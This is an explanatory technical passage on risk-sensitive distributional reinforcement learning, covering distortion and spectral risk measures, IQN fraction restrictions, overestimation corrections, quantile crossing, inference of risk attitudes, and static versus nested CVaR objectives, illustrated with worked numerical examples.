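| Wang(η) | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − η) |
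| Power, averse | 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/k) | 1 − (1 − u)^k |
| Power, seeking | τ^(1/k) | u^k |
| CPW(η) | τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η) | the inverse, found numerically |
| Norm(n) | the average of n uniform draws takes the place of β(τ) | for n = 3, 4.5u³ up to u = 1/3 |

The distortion functions follow from the maps by inversion, and they show how much weight each rule puts on the tails:

| Rule | Weight on the worst 5% of returns | Weight on the best 5% |
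|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 5% | 5% |
| CVaR(0.25) | 20% | 0% |
| Wang(−0.75) | 18.5% | 0.8% |
| Power(−1) | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| CPW(0.71) | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Norm(3) | 0.06% | 0.06% |

When returns are normally distributed, the Wang rule shifts the whole distribution by η standard deviations without changing its shape, because the quantile at β(τ) is the mean plus (Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) standard deviations. *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* (Wang, 1999) gives this result and also recovers the standard option-pricing model, the Black–Scholes formula, from the same rule. Unlike CVaR, the Wang rule gives every quantile some weight, which breaks the tie between B and C from the previous section. At η = −0.75, B scores about 2.3, and C, which has a 20% chance of 20, scores about 1.1.

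Power(−1) scores an action by the expected value of the lower of two independent draws from its return distribution, and Power(1) by the expected value of the higher. For Power(−1), this is because the chance that the lower draw is at most z is 1 − (1 − F(z))², which is the averse distortion for k = 2. B scores 2.5 under Power(−1) and 7.5 under Power(1).

The risk-averse rules differ more in how they weight rare disasters than in how they weight the worst 5% of returns. If a disaster has a probability of 0.01%, Power(−1) about doubles its weight, CVaR(0.25) multiplies it by 4, and Wang(−0.75) multiplies it by about 15. As the disaster becomes rarer, the Wang multiple grows without limit, while the multiples for Power(−1) and CVaR(0.25) never exceed 2 and 4.

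In the 1996 paper, Wang tested how such a limit affects insurance premiums, using two risks with an average loss of 1. The first was a loss of 4 with probability 1/4. The second had a tail so heavy that its variance was infinite. Wang set seven formulas so that each charged 1.3 for the first risk. Only the formula with unlimited weight on extreme losses charged more than 1.3 for the second. The other six, including the averse power rule, charged less. Unlimited weight does not guarantee a higher premium for the heavy-tailed risk, however, since Wang also constructed a formula that has it and still charges less.

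Heavy weight on the extremes also causes a problem for a learning agent, because the score then depends on quantiles that the agent has seldom observed and that a few dozen random draws may miss.

### Prospect theory's weighting, turned over

CPW stands for cumulative probability weighting, an idea from prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people choose between gambles. People tend to act as if unlikely extreme outcomes were more probable than they are, which helps to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Dabney and colleagues set η to 0.71, the value that George Wu and Richard Gonzalez found in 1996 to fit human choices best.

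The values at the two ends can be worked out by hand. Since 0.05^0.71 ≈ 0.1192 and 0.95^0.71 ≈ 0.9642, the sum in the denominator is 1.0834, and raising it to the power 1/0.71 gives 1.1195. So

CPW(0.05) = 0.1192 / 1.1195 ≈ 0.106

CPW(0.95) = 0.9642 / 1.1195 ≈ 0.861

As a distortion function, the curve gives the worst 5% of returns 10.6% of the weight and the best 5% 13.9%, so it overweights both tails, as in prospect theory. IQN instead uses the curve as a sampling map, which underweights both tails. Five percent of the draws land between 0 and 0.106 and another 5% between 0.861 and 1, so the worst 10.6% of returns and the best 13.9% each get only 5% of the weight.

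For example, a lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing has a mean of 5. An agent that uses CPW(0.71) as the distortion function values the ticket at 13.9 and would choose it over a certain 5, but an agent that uses CPW(0.71) as the sampling map values it at about 1.0 and would take the certain 5.

Dabney and colleagues note that CPW(0.71) and Norm(3) reduce the influence of the tails, which fits the sampling map. The CPW(0.71) agent therefore distorts probabilities in roughly the opposite direction to people, even though its curve was fitted to human choices. It underweights rare disasters, much as the range [0.25, 0.75] ignores them, so it is not risk-averse.

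An agent that should imitate the human weighting can avoid the inversion by weighting quantiles directly. With N equally spaced quantiles, the k-th gets the weight

w_k = g(k/N) − g((k − 1)/N)

For N = 20 and g = CPW(0.71), the lowest quantile gets 0.106 and the highest gets 0.139.

### Spectral and coherent measures

A distortion risk measure whose weight φ never increases from the worst quantile to the best is a *spectral risk measure*, a class that Carlo Acerbi introduced in 2002. The previous section derived the same condition for strong risk aversion. CVaR, the Wang rule with negative η and the averse power rule are spectral, but CPW and Norm are not. Wu and colleagues note that the term is also used more loosely for any distortion risk measure with a density of weights, so a measure called spectral is not necessarily risk-averse.

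Every spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. φ can be pictured as a staircase that descends from left to right and is cut into horizontal slabs. Each slab starts at 0 and has constant height, so it is a scaled CVaR weighting. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) use this decomposition, due to Shigeo Kusuoka, to let a designer build a risk profile from a few CVaR levels. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.25 puts weight 2.5 on each quantile in the worst quarter and 0.5 on each of the rest. Under this profile, A scores 4, B 2.5 and C 2.

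*Coherence* is a standard that financial mathematicians set for measures of risk. For scores where higher is better, it has four conditions:

- A return that is never lower than another does not score lower.
- Adding a constant to the return adds that constant to the score.
- Multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- The sum of two returns scores at least as much as their separate scores added together.

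The last condition reflects the benefit of diversification. Two gambles held together may partly offset each other, so the pair should never be rated worse than the sum of their separate ratings. Every distortion risk measure meets the first three conditions. Wang works with losses instead of returns and shows that the fourth holds if and only if g is concave, so the coherent distortion risk measures are the spectral ones.

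Upper ranges fail the fourth condition. Let X and Y each return 10 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, but never both return 10 at the same time. Over the range [0.75, 1], each scores 10. Their sum returns 10 with probability 0.5, so it also scores 10, but the condition requires 20. Doubling the stake on X scores 20, so an agent with this range prefers one large bet to two smaller ones with the same total mean. For costs, the directions are reversed, so averaging the upper range is coherent.

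The difference arises because CVaR at level α is the lowest mean reachable by changing the probabilities of outcomes, as long as no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/α. A single change applied to X + Y cannot lower its mean below the sum of the lowest means reached by choosing changes separately for X and for Y, so the CVaR of X + Y is at least the sum of the two CVaRs. The upper-tail mean is the highest mean reachable under the same kind of limit, so the inequality is reversed.

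An agent's return is a sum of rewards, even though an agent that picks one action at a time holds no portfolio. A coherent score of the return is therefore at least the sum of the scores of the individual rewards.

### Free weights on the quantiles

All the rules so far have one or two parameters. Zhang and colleagues, in the 2026 navigation method that they call PAIQN, let every quantile have its own weight. The agent reads K quantiles at the midpoints τ_k = (k − ½)/K and scores an action by

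Q_w(s, a) = Σ w_k z_k

where z_k is the estimated return at τ_k, and the weights are not negative and add up to 1. Nothing forces them to fall from worst to best, so they can also express attitudes that are neither averse nor seeking.

During training, PAIQN draws the weights at random. It first draws K shares x_k that add up to 1, from a distribution that usually concentrates most of the total on a few quantiles. It then computes

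w̃_k = max(1 + Δ(K·x_k − 1), 0)

and divides each w̃_k by their sum. The number Δ controls how far the weights may stray from equality. It starts at 5,000, where the agent may judge actions by a handful of quantiles, and shrinks slightly faster than 1/t with the number of steps t. It falls below 1 after about 5,000 steps. From then on, the weights are a blend of equal weights, with share 1 − Δ, and the random shares, with share Δ.

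After training, the agent uses worst-case weights instead. It reads K = 64 quantiles, and the score of each action is the lowest weighted average that it can reach with weights close to equal:

Q_ρ(s, a) = min Σ w_k z_k, subject to Σ w_k log(K·w_k) ≤ ρ

The sum in the constraint is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal weights. It is 0 when the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven, so the radius ρ limits how pessimistic the agent may be. Setting the slope of the Lagrangian to zero gives

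w_k = exp(−λz_k) / Σ exp(−λz_j)

where the sum runs over all K quantiles. The agent finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval until the divergence equals ρ. Lower returns get more weight and no weight reaches zero. If ρ is so large that all the weight can sit on the lowest return, the score is simply that return.

Half of B's quantiles are 0 and half are 10. With ρ = 0.005, the value Zhang and colleagues use for a simulated boat, the lower half gets about 55% of the weight and B scores 4.5. This is still more than A's certain 4, and the agent would switch to A only at a radius of about 0.02. For small radii, the score is approximately the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations, which is 0.1 standard deviations for the boat and 0.014 for a simulated drone, where ρ = 0.0001. CVaR at 0.25 subtracts about 1.27 standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so the worst case in PAIQN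 is a mild form of risk aversion.

No single distortion function describes this rule, because the weights depend on the sizes of the returns as well as their ranks. The rule is still coherent, apart from the error of using only 64 quantiles, because it is also the lowest mean return over a fixed set of altered probability distributions. Risk theorists call it entropic value at risk.

Zhang and colleagues present the worst case as protection against not knowing the right risk preference, and as an alternative to tuning a CVaR level. But the minimum always moves weight towards low returns, so although the radius contains many preferences, the result is a single risk-averse attitude whose strength depends on ρ. The designer still has to choose ρ, which Zhang and colleagues did by testing on separate validation scenarios.

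## Risk attitude and value estimation told apart

A sampling range, a distortion function and a set of free weights each turn a return distribution into a score. Learning the distribution is a separate problem. Estimating it means predicting which returns will follow an action under a given policy, and how often each will occur. Running the policy many times can show whether these estimates are correct, but it cannot prove a risk attitude wrong, because the attitude determines how the agent ranks the distributions.

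### Restricting each set of fractions

An IQN update uses prediction fractions, target fractions and action fractions. A programmer who wants a cautious agent could restrict any of these to [0, 0.25], with very different results.

Restricting the action fractions changes how the agent ranks its actions, but the agent still learns the whole quantile function of each action. Its estimate for action B therefore includes both possible returns, 0 and 10, even though it ranks action A, which always returns 4, higher.

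Restricting the prediction fractions leaves the rest of the quantile function untrained. The network still produces an output at τ = 0.9, but no loss ties that output to the returns. This affects even an agent that averages only the worst quarter, because its training targets use the next state's return at fractions from the whole interval. Untrained outputs enter those targets and distort the low quantiles of earlier states too.

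Restricting the target fractions changes the learned distribution itself, because the agent then trains on only part of what can happen next.

Dabney and colleagues apply the risk attitude only to the fractions used to choose actions. Lyu and Amato describe the same approach, in which agents learn realistic estimates and use the higher quantiles only to make decisions. But their formula for the training error draws both the prediction and the target fractions from the distorted distribution. Implementing that formula produces inflated estimates, which Lyu and Amato explicitly say their agents do not have.

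### Ten steps with restricted targets

Suppose an episode has ten steps, each of which pays 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does, and γ = 1. The true mean return is 5. Let Zₖ be the return the agent learns to expect with k steps left.

With one step left there is no next state, so the restriction has nothing to act on. The agent correctly learns that Z₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rest follows by induction:

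- **Targets from [0, 0.25].** Suppose that Zₖ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its quantile function is 0 over the whole range, so every target for the step before is the reward plus 0. Zₖ₊₁ is therefore also 0 or 1.
- **Targets from [0.75, 1].** Suppose that Zₖ is k − 1 or k with equal probability. Its quantile function is k over the whole range, so every target for the step before is the reward plus k. Zₖ₊₁ is therefore k or k + 1.

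| Steps left | True mean | Learned return, targets from [0, 0.25] | Mean | Learned return, targets from [0.75, 1] | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 9 or 10 | 9.5 |

The agent with low targets predicts a return of 0 or 1, but such returns occur in only about 1% of episodes. This estimate is far too low even for a cautious agent, because the worst quarter of true returns averages about 3.05, while the worst quarter of the learned distribution averages 0.

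Small restrictions also add up. If the agent leaves out only the best 8% of the next state's returns in each target, the learned mean over ten steps is about 3.9.

Some researchers deliberately apply a risk measure at every step. Kose and Ruszczynski (2020) do this for a nested risk objective in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods* and prove that their methods converge with probability 1. Such a method can be correct for its objective, but its values do not predict the return.

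With the full range, each target is a fair sample of what may come next. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show how learning fails when the targets are not fair samples. They tried to learn *expectiles*, which minimise a lopsided squared error, just as quantiles minimise a lopsided absolute error. The expectile at 0.5 is the mean. When they used the expectiles themselves as samples of the next return, the learned distribution collapsed towards a single value along a chain of states.

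For example, the gamble between 0 and 10 has expectiles of 2.5 and 7.5 at levels 0.25 and 0.75. An agent that treats these two numbers as the possible returns halves the spread, and halves it again at every earlier state. Rowland and colleagues avoid this collapse by first constructing a distribution that has the learned expectiles, then sampling from it.

They also proved that, within a wide class of statistics, the only ones Bellman updates can learn exactly are moments, such as the mean and the mean square. These updates can therefore only approximate a finite set of quantiles, even with unrestricted fractions, though the error has a known bound.

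### How the attitude enters the estimates

The separation is incomplete even when the prediction and target fractions cover the whole interval. Each target depends on a next action, and IQN chooses that action with the same risk-sensitive policy the agent uses to act. The risk attitude therefore affects which policy's returns the agent estimates.

Suppose that an action earns no reward itself but leads to a state that offers A, B and C, where C returns 20 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. With γ = 1, the agent learns the following about the earlier action:

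| Attitude | Next action | Learned return of the earlier action | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, [0, 0.25] | A | 4 for certain | 4 |
| Risk-neutral, [0, 1] | B | 0 or 10 with equal probability | 5 |
| Risk-seeking, [0.75, 1] | C | 20 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 4 |

Each of the three distributions is correct for the policy of the agent that learned it, but they are not interchangeable. Suppose the first state also offers a guaranteed 4.5. A neutral agent turns it down because going on to B is worth 5 on average. If a programmer averages all the quantiles in the averse agent's network, the agent still accepts the 4.5, because the network has learned a return of 4 for going on to B.

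A programmer could instead choose the next action in the targets by its mean return and use the risk attitude only for acting. The estimates would then not depend on the attitude, but they would describe a risk-neutral policy that the agent does not follow. Risk attitude and value estimation are fully separate only when the policy being evaluated is fixed in advance. Even then, an agent that gathers its own data will have better estimates for the actions its attitude leads it to try.

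### Pessimism about uncertain estimates

An agent may avoid a gamble because the outcome is random (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because the agent has too little data on it (*epistemic* uncertainty). Dabney and colleagues call these intrinsic and parametric uncertainty.

More data can help distinguish risk aversion from uncertainty about value estimates. Suppose two agents choose between A and B, and B has so far returned 10 in exactly half of n tries and 0 in the rest. The risk-averse agent scores B by the worst quarter of its returns. The unsure agent is neutral about risk but subtracts two standard errors from its estimate of the mean, a common way to guard against overestimation. B's returns have a standard deviation of 5, so the unsure agent's score for B is 5 − 10/√n.

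| Tries of B | Risk-averse agent's score | Unsure agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 0 | 4 |
| 400 | 0 | 4.5 |

After four tries, both agents give B the same score and take the certain 4. After more than 100 tries, the unsure agent switches to B, but the risk-averse agent never does.

The test works only if the new data confirm the old estimate. If B turned out to return 10 in 90% of tries, the worst quarter of its returns would average 6, and the risk-averse agent would switch too because it had corrected its estimate, with no change in its risk attitude.

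Much of the pessimism in reinforcement learning is meant to correct overestimation. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. For example, if two actions are both worth 5 and each estimate is independently 4 or 6 with equal probability, the higher estimate averages 5.5. Training then passes this excess back to the estimates for earlier states.

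*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov et al., 2020) introduces TQC, a method for reducing overestimation. TQC pools several critics' quantile estimates for the next state, drops the highest (typically about 8%) and trains every critic on the rest. To update the policy, it averages all the critics' estimates, because these already reflect the truncated targets. TQC therefore truncates the distribution in the targets but not when choosing actions, whereas IQN does the reverse to express a risk attitude.

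In simulated robot control, TQC scored higher on average than the three established methods it was compared with. On one running task, it reached about 18,100 points, against 15,100 for the best of the others. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose the size of the cut separately for each task, and *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes it as needing tuning for each environment. This tuning is meant to produce a high average return, which is what a risk-neutral designer would want.

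The cut can still produce risk-averse behaviour because, as Kuznetsov and colleagues point out, it lowers an estimate more when the returns vary more. With accurate estimates, an agent that drops the best 8% from every target values the ten-step gamble at 3.9 and prefers a certain 4, although the gamble is worth 5. More data will not change this choice, because the size of the cut does not depend on how much data the agent has. The test with more data therefore shows how an agent behaves, which may differ from what its designer intended.

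### Asymmetric learning rates

An agent can also be risk-averse without learning a distribution at all. Ordinary value learning compares each new target with the current estimate and moves the estimate by a fixed share of the difference, the *temporal-difference error* δ. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, transform these errors during learning and leave the return itself unchanged. They proved that the resulting algorithms converge with probability 1 under the usual conditions. *A Competition of Critics in Human Decision-Making* gives the update in a simple form, with learning rate α and a risk parameter k between −1 and 1:

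Q ← Q + α(1 + k)δ if δ > 0

Q ← Q + α(1 − k)δ if δ < 0

When k is negative, disappointments move the estimate more than pleasant surprises do, and the agent is risk-averse. For B, the upward and downward corrections balance when

0.5(1 + k)(10 − Q) = 0.5(1 − k)Q

which gives Q = 5(1 + k). At k = −0.5, the agent values B at 2.5 and prefers the certain 4 of A. More data will not change that, so this is a lasting aversion to risk. But it is part of the value itself. The agent stores the single number 2.5 for B and cannot distinguish B from a certain 2.5. To make it neutral, a programmer would have to train it again.

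The asymmetry also acts at every step. In the ten-step episode, each step adds 0.25 to the value, where a symmetric learner would add 0.5, so the total is 2.5. Applying the same asymmetry once, to the returns of whole episodes, gives about 4.3.

The value such an agent learns for B is an expectile, at the fraction (1 + k)/2. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average over next states with an expectile for two other purposes, to counter overestimation and to protect the agent against changes in its environment. In the paper's experiments, this worked better against overestimation than the usual remedy of training two critics and taking the lower estimate.

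Unequal learning rates can also make an agent optimistic for reasons unrelated to risk. In *hysteretic Q-learning*, which Lyu and Amato describe, agents in a team learn more slowly from bad results because a teammate's experiments may have caused them. If the rate for bad results is 0.4 times the rate for good ones, the agent values B at about 7.1. Lyu and Amato note that agents using such methods can mistake a lucky reward for successful cooperation.

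Quantile regression also weights errors unequally, but this does not express a risk attitude. An agent that averages the resulting quantiles over all fractions is still risk-neutral.

A later paper, also titled *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, applies a utility function to each error. This in effect transforms the rewards and the transition probabilities. With a suitable function, the agent reproduces patterns from prospect theory, such as different attitudes to gains and losses.

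### Errors in the tails

An agent has few observations from which to estimate rare outcomes. Suppose an agent scores actions by the average of their worst 2% of returns, and action E returns 10 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01. E's correct score is −5, so the agent should prefer A, which always returns 4. But after 100 tries of E, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never seen the −20, so it scores E at 10 and chooses it. There is also a 26% chance that it has seen the −20 at least twice and scores E at −20. These errors look like daring and extreme caution, respectively, though the agent's risk attitude is the same in both cases.

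A network's quantile estimates may also be out of order, an error called *quantile crossing*. Suppose the estimates at fractions 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are 4, 0, 6 and 10. An agent that scores actions by the estimate at the lowest fraction gives this action 4, although the lowest estimate is 0. Crossing within a range does not affect the average over that range, but crossing at its edge makes the average include estimates that belong outside the range.

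*Risk-Aware Generative Inpainting for Optimized Design Editing of EV Battery Cooling Channels* (Jeong, Lee and Kang, 2026) measures how common the problem can be. The system it describes improves the layout of cooling channels in car batteries by repeatedly erasing a small area and having a generative model redraw it. Because the result is random, the system uses IQN's architecture to predict a distribution of improvements for each area. The researchers trained one version of the network with temporal-difference learning, in which the network's own estimates form part of the targets, and another on the same data with direct regression on observed outcomes.

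| Check for crossing | Temporal-difference learning | Direct regression |
|---|---|---|
| Five fractions | 9–32% | 1.0% |
| 100 fractions | 41–48% | 41–48% |

Both methods ranked the candidate areas about equally well, so comparing rankings alone would not have shown the difference. A coarse grid can also hide most of the crossing.

Jeong and colleagues chose direct regression. Within the ranges the system uses for decisions, 7–20% of its quantiles still crossed. Observed outcomes fell at an average position of 0.36 to 0.41 in the predicted distributions, compared with 0.5 for a well-calibrated model, so the model tended to predict too much improvement. Forcing the quantiles into order did not fix this and made the system's choices worse. The researchers therefore use the distributions only to rank areas.

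Moving from the averse range to the seeking one still made the results more variable in all seven configurations tested. The seeking range also produced a larger average improvement than the neutral one. With exact distributions, no range can give a better average result for a single choice than the neutral one, so the extra improvement may come from errors in the estimates or from interactions between the system's 20 consecutive edits.

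### Inferring an attitude from choices

An observer who sees only an agent's actions has to infer which of these causes explains them. Suppose that an agent always takes the certain 4 over B. Three explanations fit this choice. The agent may average only the worst quarter of returns. It may maximize the expected value of the utility √z, which is also higher for A. Or it may be risk-neutral and believe that B returns 10 only 30% of the time, which would make B worth 3.

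Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover an agent's rewards from its behaviour, has a similar problem even when the agent's risk attitude is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the basic result for agents that maximise expected return plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Even when the transition probabilities and discount factor are known, behaviour identifies the rewards only up to a *potential*, an arbitrary number attached to each state. Adding the next state's discounted potential to each reward and subtracting the current state's potential does not change the agent's behaviour.

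*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that two models may produce the same policy but differ in what their rewards, random influences and hidden constraints mean. If a model leaves out something that matters to the traveller, the learned reward may include its effect. For example, a commuter who avoids a fast but unreliable route may dislike risk or may have a train to catch.

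Studies of human learning face the same ambiguity. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, Niv and colleagues found in 2012 that people who learned faster from bad surprises than from good ones were more risk-averse. But *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* shows that a model with equal learning rates can also produce varied risk preferences if it represents rewards on a curved scale. Risky choices alone therefore do not establish that a person's learning rates differ.

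One solution is to assume a risk attitude and infer the rewards. Wu and colleagues infer full reward distributions from demonstrations, but they fix the risk measure before each run, by default as the average of the worst 5% of returns. Their results therefore depend on that assumption and cannot show whether the demonstrator has that risk attitude.

In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) infer an agent's risk attitude. They ask the agent to choose between two gambles whose distributions it can see, which removes the uncertainty about its beliefs. After each answer, they update the probability of every risk measure in a finite list of candidates. They usually pick the next question that best separates the two most probable candidates.

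A well-chosen pair of options can reveal more about an agent's risk attitude than the choice between A and B. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain 4 and a gamble that returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. An agent that averages the worst quarter of the return distribution values the gamble at 6 and takes it. An agent that averages the worst tenth values the gamble at 0 and takes the certain 4. Both agents would choose A over B, so that choice could not distinguish them.

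Liu and colleagues prove that for any two distortion functions, some question can separate them unless one is a constant multiple of the other. That exception never applies to two different functions that both end at 1, like those in the previous section. Similar functions are still hard to tell apart, because the upper bound on how well a question can separate them shrinks with the square of the distance between them.

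In their simulations, agents answered questions about 100 stocks. The method identified an agent's risk measure after about 100 questions, even when the agent followed its own preferences only 60% of the time. They also tested agents whose risk measures were missing from the list of candidates. One agent cared about the average of its worst 5% of losses, and the method selected the closest candidate, the average of the worst 10%. In another such test, the probability of the nearby candidate rose to 1, so a high probability does not show that the list contains the agent's actual measure.

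## Why stepwise risk-greedy choice can miss the best policy

An agent that scores actions by a sampling range or a distortion function does so in every state, using only the return still to come, and takes the action with the best score. This is *stepwise risk-greedy choice*, and it is how IQN acts. Designers, however, usually want a good score for the return of the whole episode. Stepwise choice achieves this for a risk-neutral agent, but for nearly every other risk attitude it can produce a poor policy.

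### Why choosing by the mean works

The distributional Bellman equation in the first section evaluates a fixed policy, and repeated updates converge to the true return distributions. An agent that is looking for a good policy must also pick the next action. If it picks by the mean, the update is

TZ(s, a) ≗ R(s, a) + γZ(S′, a*)

where a* is the action with the highest mean return in S′.

The mean of the right-hand side is the mean reward plus γ times the probability-weighted average of the next states' mean returns. If one next state has probability 0.3 and a better choice there raises its mean return by 1, the mean return in the current state rises by 0.3γ, regardless of what happens in the other next states or what the agent has already earned. A better choice later never lowers the mean return of an earlier state, so the agent can make each choice separately.

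Bellemare and colleagues proved that the means converge. Each application of T to two guesses reduces the largest difference between their means to at most γ times its previous value. The distance between the distributions, however, can grow. In an example based on theirs, a state offers a certain 0 or a gamble that returns 1.05 or −0.95 with equal probability. An earlier state leads straight to it, with no reward and no discounting. The agent's estimates are all correct except that it places both outcomes of the gamble 0.1 too low. It therefore estimates the gamble's mean as −0.05, chooses the certain 0 and assigns this 0 to the earlier state. The largest error in the means falls from 0.1 to 0.05, but the largest W₁ distance from the true distributions grows from 0.1 to 1.

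The next update fixes the problem in this example, but the problem can persist when two actions have exactly the same mean. If a state offers a certain 5 and the gamble between 0 and 10, tiny errors may change which one the agent chooses from one update to the next, and this changes the distribution it passes back. A risk-neutral agent loses nothing, since the mean is 5 either way.

### Choosing by a risk score

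A risk-sensitive agent replaces the mean with its own score when it picks the next action:

T′Z(s, a) ≗ R(s, a) + γZ(S′, a′)

where a′ is the action whose return distribution in S′ has the highest score. This is the *risk-greedy Bellman operator*. An IQN update approximates it when the agent draws its action fractions from a narrower range, such as [0, 0.25]. The agent still passes back the full distribution of the action it picks.

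*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which stepwise risk-greedy choice does badly. Each episode has two steps, without discounting. At each step, the agent can take a certain reward of −5 or a gamble that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The agent scores returns by CVaR at level 0.1, the average of the worst tenth.

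At the second step, losses make up the entire worst tenth of outcomes from gambling, so gambling scores −10 and the agent accepts −5 instead. Because it will accept −5 at the second step, gambling at the first would give a total of 95 or −15 and score −15. Accepting −5 at both steps scores −10, so the agent does that.

| Choices | Return of the episode | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −5, then −5 | −10 for certain | −10 |
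| Gamble once, −5 once | 95 (probability 0.9) or −15 (0.1) | −15 |
| Gamble twice | 200 (0.81), 90 (0.18) or −20 (0.01) | 79 |

When the agent gambles twice, the worst tenth of returns consists of 0.01 of probability at −20 and 0.09 at 90, so

CVaR = (0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90) / 0.1 = (−0.2 + 8.1) / 0.1 = 79

Zhou and colleagues print 7.9, which is the sum before the division by 0.1. Gambling twice is the best policy with either figure.

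An agent that ignored risk would gamble twice, since each gamble has a mean of 89, and would achieve a CVaR of 79. The agent that tries to maximise CVaR at every step gets −10. This gap grows without limit as the win gets larger. If a win is worth W instead of 100, gambling twice has a CVaR of 0.9W − 11, but the stepwise agent still accepts −5 both times because its score for a single gamble does not depend on W.

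The stepwise agent misjudges the second gamble. It loses the first gamble with probability 0.1, so the episodes in which it loses are exactly the worst tenth. To raise the average return of that tenth, the agent should choose by the mean once it has lost. Gambling again gives an average of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × −20 = 79 in those episodes, compared with −15 for accepting −5. The stepwise agent instead applies CVaR at 0.1 again, so it considers only the worst tenth of the worst tenth.

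### Static and nested objectives

To call a policy the best, one first has to say what it should maximise, and two objectives are in common use. A *static* risk objective applies the score once, to the return of the whole episode. A *nested* risk objective, which many papers call dynamic, applies the score at every step, starting from the last. For an episode with three rewards, the two are

static: score[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂]

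nested: score[R₀ + γ · score[R₁ + γ · score[R₂]]]

The nested objective reduces everything that can happen after a step to one number before it scores the step itself. It computes each inner score for the state the agent has reached by then. The risk-greedy operator also uses a score at every step, but only to pick actions.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) compares static and nested CVaR at 0.5 in a two-step episode. Each step goes one of two ways with equal probability, so there are four equally likely endings. The two highest costs among them are 4 and 2. Static CVaR averages the worse half of the endings, which gives 3. Nested CVaR assumes the worse half of the transitions at each step, which leaves only the ending that costs 4.

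Over many steps, this caution can become extreme. In a task from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), an agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or enter a series of chance events. The agent loses 5 only if four events in a row go wrong, each with a probability of 0.1, so the chance of that loss is 1 in 10,000. Under the nested CVaR at 0.1, all four count as certain to go wrong, so the risky option has a value of −5 and the agent accepts the loss of 4. The possible loss of 5 changes the static CVaR by only about 0.005.

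Lim and Malik (2022) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that a nested objective can also be too optimistic. For example, suppose that with probability 0.1, the agent reaches a state that returns 0. Otherwise, it reaches a state that returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9. At α = 0.2, the better state has a CVaR of 0.5, so the nested score at the start is (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 0.25. But the whole episode returns 0 with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so its static CVaR is 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05.

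The static objective is easier to interpret because it measures the tail of the total return directly, and Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) prefer it for this reason in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. The advantage of the nested objective is that it always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

A static objective may require the agent to remember what it has earned. Suppose an episode begins with a reward of 0 or 10, equally likely, after which the agent chooses between A, a certain 4, and B, which returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. With γ = 1 and α = 0.6, the possible policies score as follows:

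| Policy | CVaR of the whole return at 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Always A | 5.67 |
| Always B | 5.83 |
| A after 0, B after 10 | 5.00 |
| B after 0, A after 10 | 6.50 |

The best policy gambles after a poor start and plays safe after a good one. A stepwise agent cannot follow this policy, because it chooses between the same two distributions in both cases. It scores A at 4 and B at 1.67, so it always takes A. Lim and Malik note that in other tasks the agent can take more risk after a good start, because its return can no longer fall in the worst tail.

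### Time inconsistency

A decision maker is *time-inconsistent* if the plan it considers best now includes a choice it will consider inferior when the time comes. Static CVaR has this property, and Gagne and Dayan give an example with α = 0.1. The agent receives 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it reaches a second state, where it chooses between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

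| Choice in the second state | CVaR seen from the start | CVaR seen from the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.7 | −2 |

Evaluated from the start of the episode, the plan to gamble is better because the loss of 2 occurs in only 1% of episodes. Once the agent is in the second state, the same loss has a probability of 10% and makes up the entire worst tenth of returns.

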